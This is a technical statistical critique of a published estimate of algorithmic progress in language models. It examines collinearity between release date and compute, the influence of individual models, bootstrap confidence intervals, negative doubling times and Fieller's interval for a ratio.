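Ho and colleagues do not report the correlation r between publication date and ln C in their sample, but their other figures allow a rough guess. The middle 80% of the known compute values run from about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10²² FLOP, so if ln C is normally distributed, its standard deviation is about 4. If compute in the sample grew 4.1-fold a year, ln C rose by 1.41 a year. If the publication dates also have a standard deviation of two years, r is 1.41 × 2/4, or about 0.7, and the variance inflation factor is about 2. The factor would be 1.4 with a standard deviation of 1.5 years and about 5 with 2.5 years.

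These factors are too small to explain the wide intervals by themselves, but the actual formula is harder to fit than the simplified one because it treats parameters and training data as separate variables. With more than two explanatory variables, r² is the share of the variation in one variable that all the others together account for, and adding variables cannot reduce this share.

The exponent on data is probably the most affected, and it matters most because nearly all the measured progress is in the data term. Models trained only on a benchmark's own text all have the same data set size, so comparing them on one benchmark can't show the effect of more data. That effect has to be estimated by comparing pretrained models, which used different amounts of web text, with each other and with the earlier models. The pretrained models are also newer, so the comparison with earlier models reflects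 release date as well as data.

### The two progress coefficients

Model 7, the formula that Ho and colleagues preferred, has a second kind of collinearity, because its two date coefficients, α_year in the parameter term and β_year in the data term, multiply the same variable. If the parameter term makes up a share w of a model's predicted loss, a year of progress lowers the loss by a fraction of about

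w·α_year + (1 − w)·β_year

If w were the same for every model, no amount of data could separate the two coefficients. In practice w varies only a little. In the first version's fit, the two terms are about 2.5 and 2.2 nats for the smallest model size and data set on WikiText-103 in the reference year, and both shrink slowly as models grow.

For a model whose two loss terms are equal, the published coefficients, 0.004 for α_year and 0.036 for β_year, imply that loss falls 2.0% a year. Coefficients of −0.020 and 0.060 would imply the same rate. If the parameter term makes up 40% of the loss, the two pairs imply declines of 2.3% and 2.8% a year. Over five years, that difference amounts to about 0.07 nats on a loss of 3 nats, a third of the formula's typical prediction error.

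This helps explain why neither coefficient is significant by itself in the first version, and why α_year is still not significant in the conference version. Ho and colleagues also refitted the formula to 1,000 resampled copies of the data and plotted the two coefficients against each other. The coefficients are negatively correlated, and their sum was positive in 95.2% of the refits, and in 94.9% of those on the corrected data.

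The estimate of total progress is more precise than the separate estimates for data and parameters because their errors offset each other. If a refit attributes more progress to data, it attributes less to parameters, and the total changes little. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance, so a negative covariance reduces the variance of the total.

The published numbers allow a rough estimate of the size of this effect. The first version's table lists 0.021 for α_year and 0.023 for β_year in parentheses. If these are standard errors and the errors are independent, the sum of the coefficients, 0.040, would have a standard error of 0.031 and would be positive in about 90% of refits. The observed 95.2% corresponds to a standard error of 0.024, which implies a correlation of about −0.4 between the coefficients. This calculation assumes that the refits are normally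 distributed around the published estimates, which is only approximately true.

Ho and colleagues write that the negative correlation makes the overall doubling time always positive, but in their plot the sum of α_year and β_year is negative in about 5% of refits. Efficiency grows at a rate of α_year/α + β_year/β, not the plain sum. With the first version's exponents, a given change in β_year affects this rate about 1.7 times as much as the same change in α_year. The two pairs above both add up to 0.040, but one gives a doubling time of 8.7 months and the other 6.9. If α_year is −0.030 and β_year is 0.025, the sum is negative, but efficiency still grows by about 20% a year. This may be why the 95% interval for the doubling time is entirely positive although almost 5% of the sums are negative.

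The offsetting errors do not help to separate algorithms from compute. The correlation between α_year and β_year reflects uncertainty about whether researchers got better at using parameters or at using data. Together, the two coefficients correspond to b in the simplified formula, and the doubling time still depends on the ratio of b to β. Uncertainty about that ratio would appear as a correlation between the date coefficients and the scaling exponents, which the paper does not plot.

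### Adding models off the trend line

The most direct remedy is to collect models whose compute is unusual for their release date, such as small recent models and large early ones. Small recent models are plentiful. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and scored them on a multiple-choice test instead of by loss. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. Growth of 4.1-fold a year would produce only a 30-fold increase over that period, so the trend can't explain most of the variation in compute. If release dates were spread evenly, the correlation between release date and log compute would be about 0.45 and the variance inflation factor only 1.2.

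However, a short period makes the date coefficient harder to estimate, since 2.4 years of progress is a small signal. Small recent models may also have learned from text that a larger model wrote. Like distilled models, they would look almost as good as models trained with much more compute, so the regression would underestimate β and give too short a doubling time. Developers can also choose compute in response to the quality of their algorithms, as Whitfill argues, so models off the trend line may not show the effect of compute alone.

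Large early models would be more useful, but almost none exist. Researchers could train old designs with modern amounts of compute, but this is expensive, and old designs need careful tuning at each new size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and reports finding very little literature on scaling the recurrent LSTM networks that preceded them. A poorly tuned old model would make later algorithms look better than they are. With only a few large early models in the sample, any one could also change the fitted exponent a lot.

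More models would not solve the problem if the benefit of a better algorithm depends on scale. The experiments in the same paper suggest that loss falls more steeply with compute for transformers than for LSTMs. Suppose a new design has an exponent 0.01 higher than its predecessor's. In the simplified formula, its advantage in log loss grows by 0.01 × 1.41 = 0.014 every year along the compute trend, even without further algorithmic improvements. Because the formula has only one exponent, the regression attributes this growing advantage to compute or release date, although it depends on both the new design and the larger training runs.

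*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that growth in compute, not the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress. In its extrapolation, the efficiency advantage of recent transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as training runs get larger, while their advantage over a plain transformer stays at twofold. The 63% figure is based on experiments with models of at most 29 million parameters, so it depends on the measured difference in scaling exponents holding at much larger scales. The twofold figure is an estimate from other studies of the gain from a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. The paper did not test this gain experimentally.

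A regression could let the effect of release date vary with training compute by adding a term that multiplies date by log compute. That term would be strongly correlated with both variables, worsening the collinearity.

### Fixing the exponent from experiments

Researchers can also take β from experiments in which one team trains a single design at several sizes on the same text. Release date does not vary in such an experiment, so it cannot be confused with scale. Researchers then need the published models only for s and g, which are easier to estimate.

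*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports an exponent on compute of 0.093 for its own transformers. It compares this with 0.092 to 0.106 from Porian and colleagues, who used the same tokenizer, and 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues, who used a different tokenizer and text.

These exponents describe only the part of the loss above the irreducible floor, which the paper estimates at 1.9 nats for its own data. They must be converted before they can be compared with exponents from a formula without a floor. If the total loss is 2.9 nats, 1.0 nat, or 34%, is above the floor, so the exponent on total loss is 34% of the experimental one. The table uses this conversion and the earlier illustrative values of s and g.

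| Experimental exponent | Exponent on a total loss of 2.9 nats | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.093 | 0.032 | 4.9 months |
| 0.106 | 0.037 | 6.3 months |
| 0.154 | 0.053 | 18 months |

The result also depends on the assumed floor and the loss level. At a total loss of 3.8 nats, half of which is above the floor, an experimental exponent of 0.093 gives 11 months instead of 4.9. Subtracting the floor from every published loss before fitting would avoid choosing a single loss level, but researchers would need to know the floor for each benchmark.

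An exponent measured on one modern design may also be wrong for a sample that is more than half recurrent networks. Fixing the exponent makes the interval around the doubling time too narrow, because it leaves out uncertainty about β. Researchers would need to repeat the calculation for a range of plausible exponents and report all the results.

### Penalties and joint regions

A penalty on large coefficients makes a collinear regression more stable by favouring some coefficients over others that fit equally well. In the illustration, all pairs on the line b = s − βg predict identical losses for models on the trend, and an L1 penalty selects the pair with the smallest sum of absolute values. That sum is 0.071 if compute accounts for the whole fall in loss (β = 0.071, b = 0) and 0.10 if algorithms do (β = 0, b = 0.10), so the penalty favours an estimate of no algorithmic progress.

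The penalty's preference for the compute-only explanation depends on the unit of measurement. Measuring compute in powers of ten instead of natural logarithms makes its coefficient 2.3 times larger, so the compute-only explanation needs a coefficient of 0.163. The penalty then favours the opposite extreme, in which compute has no effect and algorithms account for everything. Models off the trend line limit how far a penalty can move the estimate, so the penalty does the most harm when collinearity is strongest.

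Cross-validation gave Ho and colleagues little basis for choosing a penalty strength. In the first version of their paper, model 7's prediction error was between 0.0486 and 0.0505 at all six strengths.

A joint confidence region represents the uncertainty accurately, though it does not make the estimate more precise. It is the set of pairs of β and b that are consistent with the data at a chosen confidence level. When release date and training compute are collinear, the region is a long, thin ellipse that slopes downward, because a higher β goes with a lower b.

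Separate intervals for the two coefficients don't show which pairs of values fit the data. If the interval for β runs from 0.03 to 0.05 and the interval for b from 0.029 to 0.058, a reader might combine the two upper ends. Together they imply that log loss fell by 0.128 a year, but it fell by 0.10 a year among the models in the illustration. A joint region excludes such pairs and lets readers who trust a particular experimental value of the exponent β find the matching values of b and calculate their own doubling time.

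A joint region gives no single number to quote or use in a forecast. For model 7, it would also need at least four dimensions, for the two exponents and the two date coefficients. A simpler option is to plot each refit's doubling time against its exponent on data. Other researchers could make this plot from the code and data that Ho and colleagues published.

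## Finding the models that drive the result

The regression estimates the effect of compute only from the minority of models off the trend line, so the doubling time could depend on a few of them. Statisticians have standard measures for finding such models, and these measures are simplest to explain for the regression of log loss on release date and log compute.

### Leverage and influence

The leverage of an observation measures how far it lies from the others in the explanatory variables, here release date and compute. The loss plays no part in it. Let d again be the amount by which a model's log compute exceeds the trend for its date, where the trend is a line fitted to the sample. The model's leverage is

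h = 1/n + (Y − Ȳ)²/S_Y + d²/S_d

Here n is the number of models, Ȳ is their average release date, and S_Y and S_d are the sums of (Y − Ȳ)² and d² over all models. Leverage lies between 1/n and 1 and averages p/n, where p is the number of coefficients. If a model's leverage is 1, the fitted formula reproduces its recorded loss exactly, even if the record is wrong.

The last term, d²/S_d, is the partial leverage for compute. It is one model's share of the variation in compute that release date does not explain, so the partial leverages of all the models add up to 1. The estimated coefficient on log compute is the sum of d × ln L over all models, divided by S_d. An error of δ in one model's log loss therefore changes the coefficient by δ × d/S_d.

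Influence is the change in the results when researchers leave an observation out. A model with high leverage has little influence if its loss agrees with what the other models predict. DFBETA is the change in a single coefficient, and for compute it is

DFBETA = (d/S_d) × r/(1 − h)

where r is the residual, the observed log loss minus the fitted one. Cook's distance, which the statistician R. Dennis Cook introduced in 1977, adds up the squared changes in all the fitted values:

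D = r² × h / (p × s² × (1 − h)²)

where s² is the estimated variance of the errors.

Cook's distance is a poor measure of a model's influence on the doubling time. Leaving out a model can shift the estimated effect from compute to release date while barely changing the predictions for models on the trend, so Cook's distance can be small even when the doubling time changes a lot. DFBETA measures the change in one coefficient, but the doubling time depends on a ratio of two. The most direct measure is the doubling time after refitting the regression without the model.

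### A toy data set

Suppose five models lie exactly on a trend along which compute grows tenfold a year. A sixth appears in year 4 with a thousandth of the compute of the other model from that year. A line fitted through all six gives these deviations, measured in powers of ten:

| Year | log₁₀ of compute | Fitted trend | Deviation d | Partial leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.375 | −0.375 | 2.5% |
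| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.625 | 0.375 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.250 | 0.750 | 10% |
| 4 | 4 | 2.875 | 1.125 | 22.5% |
| 4 | 1 | 2.875 | −1.875 | 62.5% |

The small recent model accounts directly for 62.5% of the variation that separates compute from date. It also causes the rest, since the other models deviate from the line of compute against date only because the small model tilts it. Without this model, date and compute are perfectly collinear and the regression cannot estimate any rate of progress. Its total leverage is exactly 1 (1/6 + 0.208 + 0.625).

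The squared deviations add up to 5.625, so an error of 0.1 in the small model's log loss changes the compute coefficient by 0.1 × 1.875/5.625, or 0.033 per tenfold increase in compute. An exponent of 0.05 implies that log loss falls by 0.115 for the same increase, so the change is over a quarter of the effect. The date coefficient changes by 0.033 in the opposite direction. An error of this size is realistic, since at a loss of 3 nats it corresponds to about 0.3 nats, somewhat less than the effect Ho and colleagues cite for a switch to sub-word tokens.

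The error also changes the estimated doubling time. This example assumes a true exponent of 0.05 and a true doubling time of 8 months. The second row adds a seventh model, a large early one published in year 0 with a log₁₀ compute of 3.

| Data | Small model's log loss 0.1 too low | No error | Small model's log loss 0.1 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.5 months | 8 months | 29 months |
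| Seven models | 5.2 months | 8 months | 13 months |

Including the large early model reduces the small model's partial leverage to 28% and halves the effect of the error on both coefficients. The large early model's partial leverage is also 28%, so an equal error in its loss would affect the coefficients just as much. Understating the loss of a large early model lengthens the estimated doubling time, because compute then seems to help more. Understating the loss of a small recent model shortens the estimate.

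### Real models far from the trend

In the data collected by Ho and colleagues, most of the models far from the trend are large early models such as GPT-2, which lie above it, or small recent academic models and recurrent networks published after transformers became dominant, which lie below it. Some candidates for these outliers appear in Ho and colleagues' chart of later models that match the loss of Megatron-LM, a large transformer that Nvidia published in 2019. They include ALiBi, a small transformer with a new way of encoding word positions, and SRU++, which combines recurrence with attention.

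These are also the records whose scores are hardest to compare with the rest.

| Kind of model | Problem with the record | Effect on the estimated doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Large early | Trained on web text without Wikipedia, so loss is too high | Shorter |
| Large early | Sub-word tokens, so loss is too low | Longer |
| Small recent | Whole-word vocabulary, so loss per token is too high next to sub-word models | Longer |
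| Small recent | Repeated passes over a small text, so recorded compute is too low | Shorter |
| Late recurrent | Adapts to the test text during scoring, so loss is too low | Shorter |

The overlap arises because the choices that made a model's compute unusual also made its scoring unusual. A team that trained a tiny model in 2022 was usually comparing architectures on an old benchmark, so it kept the benchmark's vocabulary and training text. A team that trained an unusually large model in 2019 was usually trying out web text and sub-word tokens.

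A definition of training data that ignores repeated passes understates a model's compute. If the small model in the toy data set had made 32 passes over its text, its actual compute would be 1.5 powers of ten higher than recorded. The recorded gap in compute would then be twice the real one, so the regression would halve the exponent and give a doubling time of 1.9 months instead of 8. In the real sample, the repeated passes of early models bias the estimate in the opposite direction, so the net effect is unclear.

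With 231 models, no single record can change the exponent as much as in the toy data set. The rough figures used earlier for the spread of compute and dates imply that S_d is about 1,860 when compute is in natural logarithms. A model released three years after the average date with 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the bottom of the range that contains 80% of the known compute values, would have used about a ten-thousandth of the trend compute for its date. Its partial leverage would be about 4.6%, more than ten times the average of 0.4%, but an error of 0.1 in its log loss would change the exponent by only 0.0005.

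Errors shared by several such models are more serious. If ten of them had log losses that were 0.1 too low, the exponent would fall from 0.05 to 0.045, the date coefficient would rise from 0.052 to 0.062, and an 8-month doubling time would become 6 months. Shared errors are likely because groups working on the same benchmark tend to copy each other's vocabulary and scoring. Checking one record at a time would miss most of their effect.

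### The cutoff-year test

Ho and colleagues let the doubling time in model 7 change once by adding an indicator that is 0 for language models published before a cutoff year and 1 for later ones. They tried cutoffs from 2016 to 2020, and only 2017 gave a sharp difference, with a much shorter doubling time afterwards.

Ho and colleagues also used this test to argue that slowing algorithmic progress does not explain why their formula attributes a falling share of gains to algorithms. If the transformer had been a one-time breakthrough, or if innovation had been declining, progress should have slowed after 2018, but with a 2018 cutoff the estimated rate rose slightly. However, the test's low statistical power weakens this argument as much as the case for a speedup.

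If the doubling time really changed at the start of 2017, cutoffs at 2016 and 2018 should also have shown a large difference. Suppose efficiency doubled every 16 months from 2014 through 2016 and every 8 months from 2017 through 2023. A 2016 cutoff would give doubling times of roughly 16 months before and 8.5 after, because the later period would include only one slow year. A 2018 cutoff would give about 13 months before and 8 after. Ho and colleagues found only marginal differences at these cutoffs.

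A few unusual early records are a better explanation. Moving the cutoff from 2016 to 2017 adds the 2016 models to the earlier period and makes that period's estimated doubling time much longer. Moving it to 2018 adds the 2017 models, and the estimate drops back. We would expect such large swings if only a few records determined the estimate.

These early models matter for the full-sample estimate too, because leverage also grows with distance from the average release date. If the average date is 2019 and the standard deviation is two years, a model from 2014 contributes 2.7% of S_Y, about six times the average. Almost all of these early models are small recurrent networks. Refitting the formula without the models published before 2017 would show how much the estimate depends on them. If the doubling time changed a lot, the claim that compute requirements have halved every eight months since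 2012 would have to be restricted to the later years.

### Leaving out one model or one paper

Neither version of the paper reports leverage, DFBETA or Cook's distance, and no other researchers appear to have published influence diagnostics for this data set. This is surprising because Ho and colleagues had already done most of the computation. Their cross-validation left out each language model in turn, but they used the fits only to measure prediction error. Each fit of model 7 also gives a doubling time, so they could have listed all 231 doubling times with almost no extra work. Others could still do this with Epoch AI's public code.

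Researchers should also refit the regression with one paper left out at a time. Ho and colleagues estimate that the errors of models from the same paper have a correlation of about 0.45, probably because these models share a tokenizer, a scoring script and a team. If a paper has three models whose scores are all too low, deleting one still leaves two that bias the estimate in the same direction. Shared errors matter less when comparing model sizes within a paper, because an error that affects every size equally cancels out.

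A few of the published robustness checks leave out larger groups of models. In the conference version, one refit excluded about 35 models that had trained on the test text or on neither benchmark text. The median doubling time hardly changed, but the exponent on parameters fell from 0.083 to 0.052, below the full sample's 90% interval (0.058 to 0.102). The doubling time was stable because nearly all the measured progress is in the data term, where the exponent rose only from 0.030 to 0.037. Leaving out all the transformers removed too much information to produce a usable estimate.

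### Leaving out the few most influential models

A group of models can have a large combined influence even if none stands out alone, but there are too many groups to try them all. Checking all 26,565 pairs of the 231 models would take about seven hours at one second per fit. There are about 4 × 10¹⁹ ways to leave out 12 models. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) proposed a fast approximation in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*. They give every observation a weight of 1 and calculate how the quantity of interest would change if one weight fell slightly. They then sort the observations by this derivative, drop those at the top of the list, and refit once. The refit gives the exact change from dropping those observations, so the worst case for a group of that size is at least that bad.

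They applied the method to published studies in economics and found that dropping less than 1% of the sample could overturn several results. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, removing one observation out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. Other results held even after 5% or 10% of the sample was removed. Standard errors did not show which results were fragile, and the problem can occur in a large sample with a correct formula. In ordinary regression it is worst when the residuals vary a lot and the explanatory variable varies little. Collinearity produces this situation by leaving only the variation in d to identify the effect of compute.

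For language models, the best quantity to track is the yearly growth rate of efficiency, because it changes smoothly through zero, where the doubling time jumps from very long to negative. The method also requires a smooth fitting criterion, but the L1 penalty in model 7 is not smooth at zero, where several of the fitted coefficients lie. To apply the method to that model, researchers would have to drop the penalty or hold those coefficients at zero.

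The published interval gives a rough idea of what to expect. The first version's 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to growth rates of 1.85 to 0.58 a year, or a standard error of about 0.32. The variance of an estimate is approximately the sum of the squared influences of the observations, so the typical influence of one model is 0.32/√231, or 0.021 a year. If the influences follow a normal distribution, leaving out the models that raise the growth rate most has these effects:

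| Models left out | Share of sample | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.99 | 8.4 months |
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.83 | 10 months |
| 12 | 5.2% | 0.47 | 18 months |
| 28 | 12% | 0 | No measured progress |

The conference version has a shorter doubling time but a wider interval, and by the same calculation, removing about 21 models would eliminate the measured progress. By the standards of the economics studies, the finding that efficiency improved at all is fairly robust, but the rate is much less so, since removing a dozen well-chosen models would double the doubling time.

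This table describes a well-behaved sample, but the real one probably has some records with much more influence than a normal distribution allows, so the table is useful mainly for comparison. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) warns that common rules of thumb, such as checking whether an effect changes sign or loses significance, can flag stable results and miss real problems. Deleting the 12 records that most affect an estimate will always change it, so a rise in the doubling time to 18 months would prove little. If deleting three or four records were enough to cause that rise, a few records would be responsible for much of the result.

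If the approximation finds no small set of models that changes the result, that finding also needs checking. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) describes cases in which such a set exists but the method misses it. The toy data set is an extreme example. The fitted formula reproduces the small recent model's loss exactly, so the residual is zero, and slightly reducing that model's weight doesn't change the fit. The approximation would therefore assign the model no influence, yet the rate can't be estimated without it. Refitting without each high-leverage model in turn guards against this.

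### Robust regression and rescoring

Robust regression gives less weight to observations that fit badly. The simplest versions use only residuals, so they would not help in the toy data set, where the decisive model has a residual of zero. Other versions also give less weight to high-leverage observations, but those are the models that separate compute from date, so this makes the collinearity worse. Broderick and colleagues found that trimming outliers from a study of cash transfers did not necessarily make its results less sensitive to deletions. If the robust and ordinary fits disagree, that is a warning, but agreement is weak evidence that the data are sound.

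Permanently deleting the influential models would cause the same difficulty. Broderick and colleagues advise against discarding results that fail their test and suggest treating those results as less applicable to somewhat different populations. Models from frontier laboratories are such a population for this data set. Analysts who know which records matter most could also choose exclusions that give the answer they want. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) raises this risk for influence methods in general. Analysts should therefore set the exclusion rules before looking at the diagnostics.

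A better use of the diagnostics is to decide which records to verify first. *Finding Most Influential Sets* mentions contaminated and duplicated records among the problems such methods can uncover. Ho and colleagues' corrections for the conference version noticeably changed their main estimate, so errors in individual records matter. A researcher could rank the models by partial leverage, check the parameter counts, data sizes and epochs of the top 20 or 30 against the original papers, and rescore them with one tokenization and one context length. This is manageable, but rescoring requires access to the model, which probably excludes many of the late recurrent networks.

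## What the confidence intervals cover

The two versions of the paper by Ho and colleagues have the same headline estimate, a doubling time of about eight months, but very different intervals. The abstract of the first version gives a 95% interval of around 5 to 14 months, and the conference abstract gives a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. With the same data and method, a 90% interval would be narrower than a 95% one. The conference interval is wider mainly because it covers a different kind of uncertainty.

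### How the bootstrap works

Ho and colleagues calculated their intervals with the bootstrap. They drew 231 models at random, with replacement, from their sample of 231, so some models appeared several times and others not at all. After refitting the formula to the resampled data, they calculated a doubling time. They usually did this 100 times and took the middle 95% of the doubling times as their 95% interval.

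The spread of the refits approximates how much the estimate would vary if a different set of similar papers had been published. Any given model is missing from about 37% of the refits, so if the doubling time depends heavily on one model, the interval will be wide, although its width does not show which model is responsible.

One hundred refits give only a rough estimate of the ends of a 95% interval, which lie near the third-shortest and third-longest doubling times. The third-lowest of 100 random draws can easily fall anywhere from the 0.6th to the 7th percentile of the full distribution. In the conference version, the lower end of what appears to be the same 95% interval is 2.6 months in one place and 2.4 in another, which correspond to 24-fold and 32-fold gains a year. Ho and colleagues fitted their formulas in online notebooks, so thousands of refits should be feasible, and they ran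 1,000 for their plot of the two date coefficients.

### One formula or many

The interval for model 7 shows how much the estimate varies across resampled data sets when the formula is fixed, so it does not account for the possibility that model 7 is the wrong formula. To account for that, Ho and colleagues also pooled the doubling times from several formulas and calculated the median and interval of the pooled values. The table gives both estimates in months.

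| | First version, March 2024 | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Model 7, median | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Model 7, 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.6 to 14.8 |
| Model 7, 90% interval | Not given | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Several formulas, median | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Several formulas, 95% interval | 1.5 to 17.6 | 0.9 to 24.6 (level not stated) |
| Several formulas, 90% interval | Not given | 1.7 to 22.5 (also labelled 95%) |
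| Abstract | About 8 (95%: 5 to 14) | About 8 (90%: 2 to 22) |

The first abstract gives the interval for model 7, while the conference abstract gives the interval for several formulas. The change between versions is much smaller when the same kind of interval is compared than it appears from the abstracts.

The conference version labels 1.7 to 22.5 months as a 95% interval in its main text but as a 90% interval in the abstract and an appendix. The 90% label is probably right, because a footnote gives a wider interval of 0.9 to 24.6 months, and the footnote's interval for model 7, 2.4 to 14.8 months, is almost identical to the 95% interval in one of the appendix tables. The legend of the main chart also swaps the two medians used throughout the text, giving 7.5 months for model 7 and 6.1 for the several formulas.

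In both versions, the combined interval for several formulas is about twice as wide on a logarithmic scale as the interval for model 7 alone. If every formula were as noisy as model 7, differences between formulas would account for just over three-quarters of the variance in the combined list. The other formulas may be noisier, which would reduce that share. More papers of the same kind would narrow the interval for model 7, but would narrow the combined interval much less unless they also showed which formula is right.

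The combined interval is not strictly a 95% confidence interval, because combining refits from different formulas does not guarantee that the procedure would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The interval also depends on which formulas are included. In the first version, Ho and colleagues combined the ten pairs of formula and penalty strength with the lowest prediction errors. According to their table of errors, these pairs include only five different formulas, and model 10 appears three times. In the conference version, they used each formula once, with its best penalty strength, and their chart shows 13 formulas. This treats the formulas more evenly, but one that predicts badly now counts as much as one that predicts well. Both lists leave out the compute-only formula, which gives much shorter doubling times.

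### Yearly gains at the two ends

A doubling time of 5 to 14 months means a yearly gain of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold, and a doubling time of 2 to 22 months means a yearly gain of 64-fold to 1.5-fold. The slow ends of the two published ranges are close together, so almost all the extra uncertainty is at the fast end. Over three years, the first range corresponds to gains of 6-fold to about 150-fold, and the second to gains of 3-fold to about 260,000-fold.

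Ho and colleagues write that there is reason to doubt the very short doubling times, which they include for transparency. Their doubt seems justified, since a two-month doubling time lasting from 2014 to 2023 would have multiplied efficiency by more than 10¹⁶. A forecaster who treats every value between 2 and 22 months as equally likely would therefore give too much weight to very fast progress.

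### Why the figures changed

Ho and colleagues corrected errors in the data and changed how they combined formulas, to better represent the uncertainty between them. The second change cannot have affected model 7, so the corrections are the only stated cause of its move from 8.4 to 6.1 months.

Corrections to the records raised the estimated growth rate of efficiency from 0.99 to 1.36 a year, slightly more than the standard error of about 0.32 implied by the first version's interval. The new estimate is within that interval, but the interval describes how much the estimate would vary with a different selection of papers, and the corrections presumably applied to largely the same papers. Errors in the records therefore affected the estimate about as much as the choice of papers would, and the bootstrap adds no allowance for errors that remain.

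Epoch AI's summary of the paper still gives the first version's interval of 5 to 14 months, which is much narrower than the interval in the conference abstract.

### Negative doubling times

For the non-transformers alone, the first version gave a 95% interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months, and the conference version gave a 90% interval of −11.7 to 8.0 months. These intervals are hard to interpret because a doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate, so it grows without bound as the rate approaches zero and changes sign when the rate crosses zero.

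| Growth rate per year | Efficiency after one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.7 times as high | 8.3 months |
| 0.2 | 1.2 times as high | 42 months |
| 0.01 | 1.01 times as high | 69 years |
| 0 | Unchanged | Infinite |
| −0.01 | 0.99 times as high | −69 years |
| −0.2 | 0.8 times as high | −42 months |
| −1.0 | 0.4 times as high | −8.3 months |

Growth rates of 0.01 and −0.01 are almost the same, but their doubling times are at opposite ends of the scale. Sorting refits by doubling time therefore puts slow decline at the bottom, slow progress at the top, and both very fast progress and very fast decline in the middle. In the 95% of refits between −30.6 and 34.8 months, efficiency either grows by more than 27% a year or falls by more than 24% a year. Taken literally, the interval excludes unchanged efficiency, although an interval this noisy should include it.

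Sorting by doubling time also distorts the median. Suppose five refits have growth rates of −0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5. The median rate is 0.5, which implies a doubling time of 16.6 months. But the doubling times are −42, 83, 16.6, 9.2 and 5.5 months, and their median is 9.2 months, because sorting treats the refit with declining efficiency as the fastest when it is the slowest. The central estimate of 8.8 months for the non-transformers is probably too short for this reason. So is the conference version's 1.7-month median for tokens seen with one epoch assumed, since its interval also includes negative values.

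The remedy is to calculate the growth rate in each refit, take the median and interval of those rates, and convert them to doubling times only at the end. If the interval for the rate runs from −0.2 to 1.5 a year, for example, the data are consistent with any doubling time longer than 5.5 months, with no progress, and with a slow decline. If every refit has a positive rate, both methods give nearly the same interval. Nearly all refits of the full sample have positive rates, but a few negative ones out of 100 would make both ends of the published interval too short.

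### An interval for a ratio

The growth rate is the ratio of a date coefficient to a scaling exponent, so it has a milder version of the same problem when the exponent is close to zero. Fieller's method produces a confidence interval for a ratio of two estimates without dividing one by the other.

Take the growth rate of effective data in model 7, which is β_year/β. If the true rate is g, then β_year − gβ is zero. The method tests every possible value of g and keeps those for which the estimate of β_year − gβ is close enough to zero, given its standard error. For a 95% interval, g stays in if

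(β_year − gβ)² ≤ 1.96² × (s_y² − 2g·c + g²·s_β²)

Here s_y and s_β are the standard errors of β_year and β, and c is the covariance between the two estimates. The bracket on the right is the variance of β_year − gβ.

In the first version's table, β_year is 0.036 (0.023) and β is 0.040 (0.011). If the numbers in parentheses are standard errors and the covariance is zero, the interval for g runs from −0.23 to 2.8 a year around an estimate of 0.90. It extends further above the estimate than below it because lowering β raises the ratio β_year/β more than raising β by the same amount lowers it. A standard approximation that treats errors in the ratio as symmetric gives −0.33 to 2.1, which leaves out rates from 2.1 to 2.8.

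The covariance matters because collinearity between date and data tends to make the errors in the two coefficients offset each other. If those errors have a correlation of −0.5, the interval becomes −0.18 to 3.6 a year, and the shortest doubling time for effective data consistent with the coefficients falls from 3.0 to 2.3 months. Ho and colleagues do not publish this covariance, but anyone could calculate it from their code and data.

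Fieller's interval has two finite ends only if the exponent is more than 1.96 times its standard error. In this example, it is 3.6 times its standard error. If it were below 1.96 times, we could not conclude that more training data lowers loss, so the interval would extend to infinity. No amount of extra data would then be a reliable equivalent for a year of progress.

Fieller's method works directly for formulas with one date coefficient and one exponent. In model 7, total progress is the sum of two ratios, so researchers need a more general procedure with the same logic. They can fix the total growth rate at each of many values, refit the other coefficients, and keep the values where the fit is not significantly worse than the best fit. The values they keep form the interval, and a plot of the error at each value shows how weakly the data favour any particular rate. Like Fieller's method,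 this procedure assumes roughly normal errors, so it is a useful check on the bootstrap but does not replace it.

### Models from the same paper

The standard bootstrap treats models as independent, although errors for models from the same paper have a correlation of about 0.45. Ho and colleagues describe this correlation as not very strong, but it considerably reduces the information in the sample. For estimating an average, three models with this correlation provide as much information as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.45), or about 1.6, independent models, and the 14 models from the OPT paper provide only as much as about 2.

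The regression that includes every model from each paper estimates the correlation between models from the same paper along with the other coefficients. It assumes that this correlation is the same for every paper and that models from different papers are uncorrelated. Ho and colleagues computed the confidence interval for this regression with a clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole papers so that models from the same paper stay together.

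The published likelihood for this regression appears to contain a misprint. In the term for the squared errors, it raises the error variance to the power of the number of models, where the variance itself should appear. The formula as printed would push the estimated correlation towards 1, so the code that produced the estimate of 0.45 probably used the correct version.

The table compares this correction with the paper's other checks on model 7. Each cell gives the median doubling time in months and its interval.

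| Check | First version (95%) | Conference version (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Correlation within papers | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) | 4.5 (1.5 to 9.9) |
| Irreducible loss | 8.8 (4.2 to 18.7) | 5.4 (2.4 to 10.8) |
| Vocabulary size | 8.0 (4.0 to 17.1) | 5.5 (2.6 to 11.8) |
| Only models that trained on the benchmark's training text but not its test text | Not run | 5.7 (1.7 to 12.6) |

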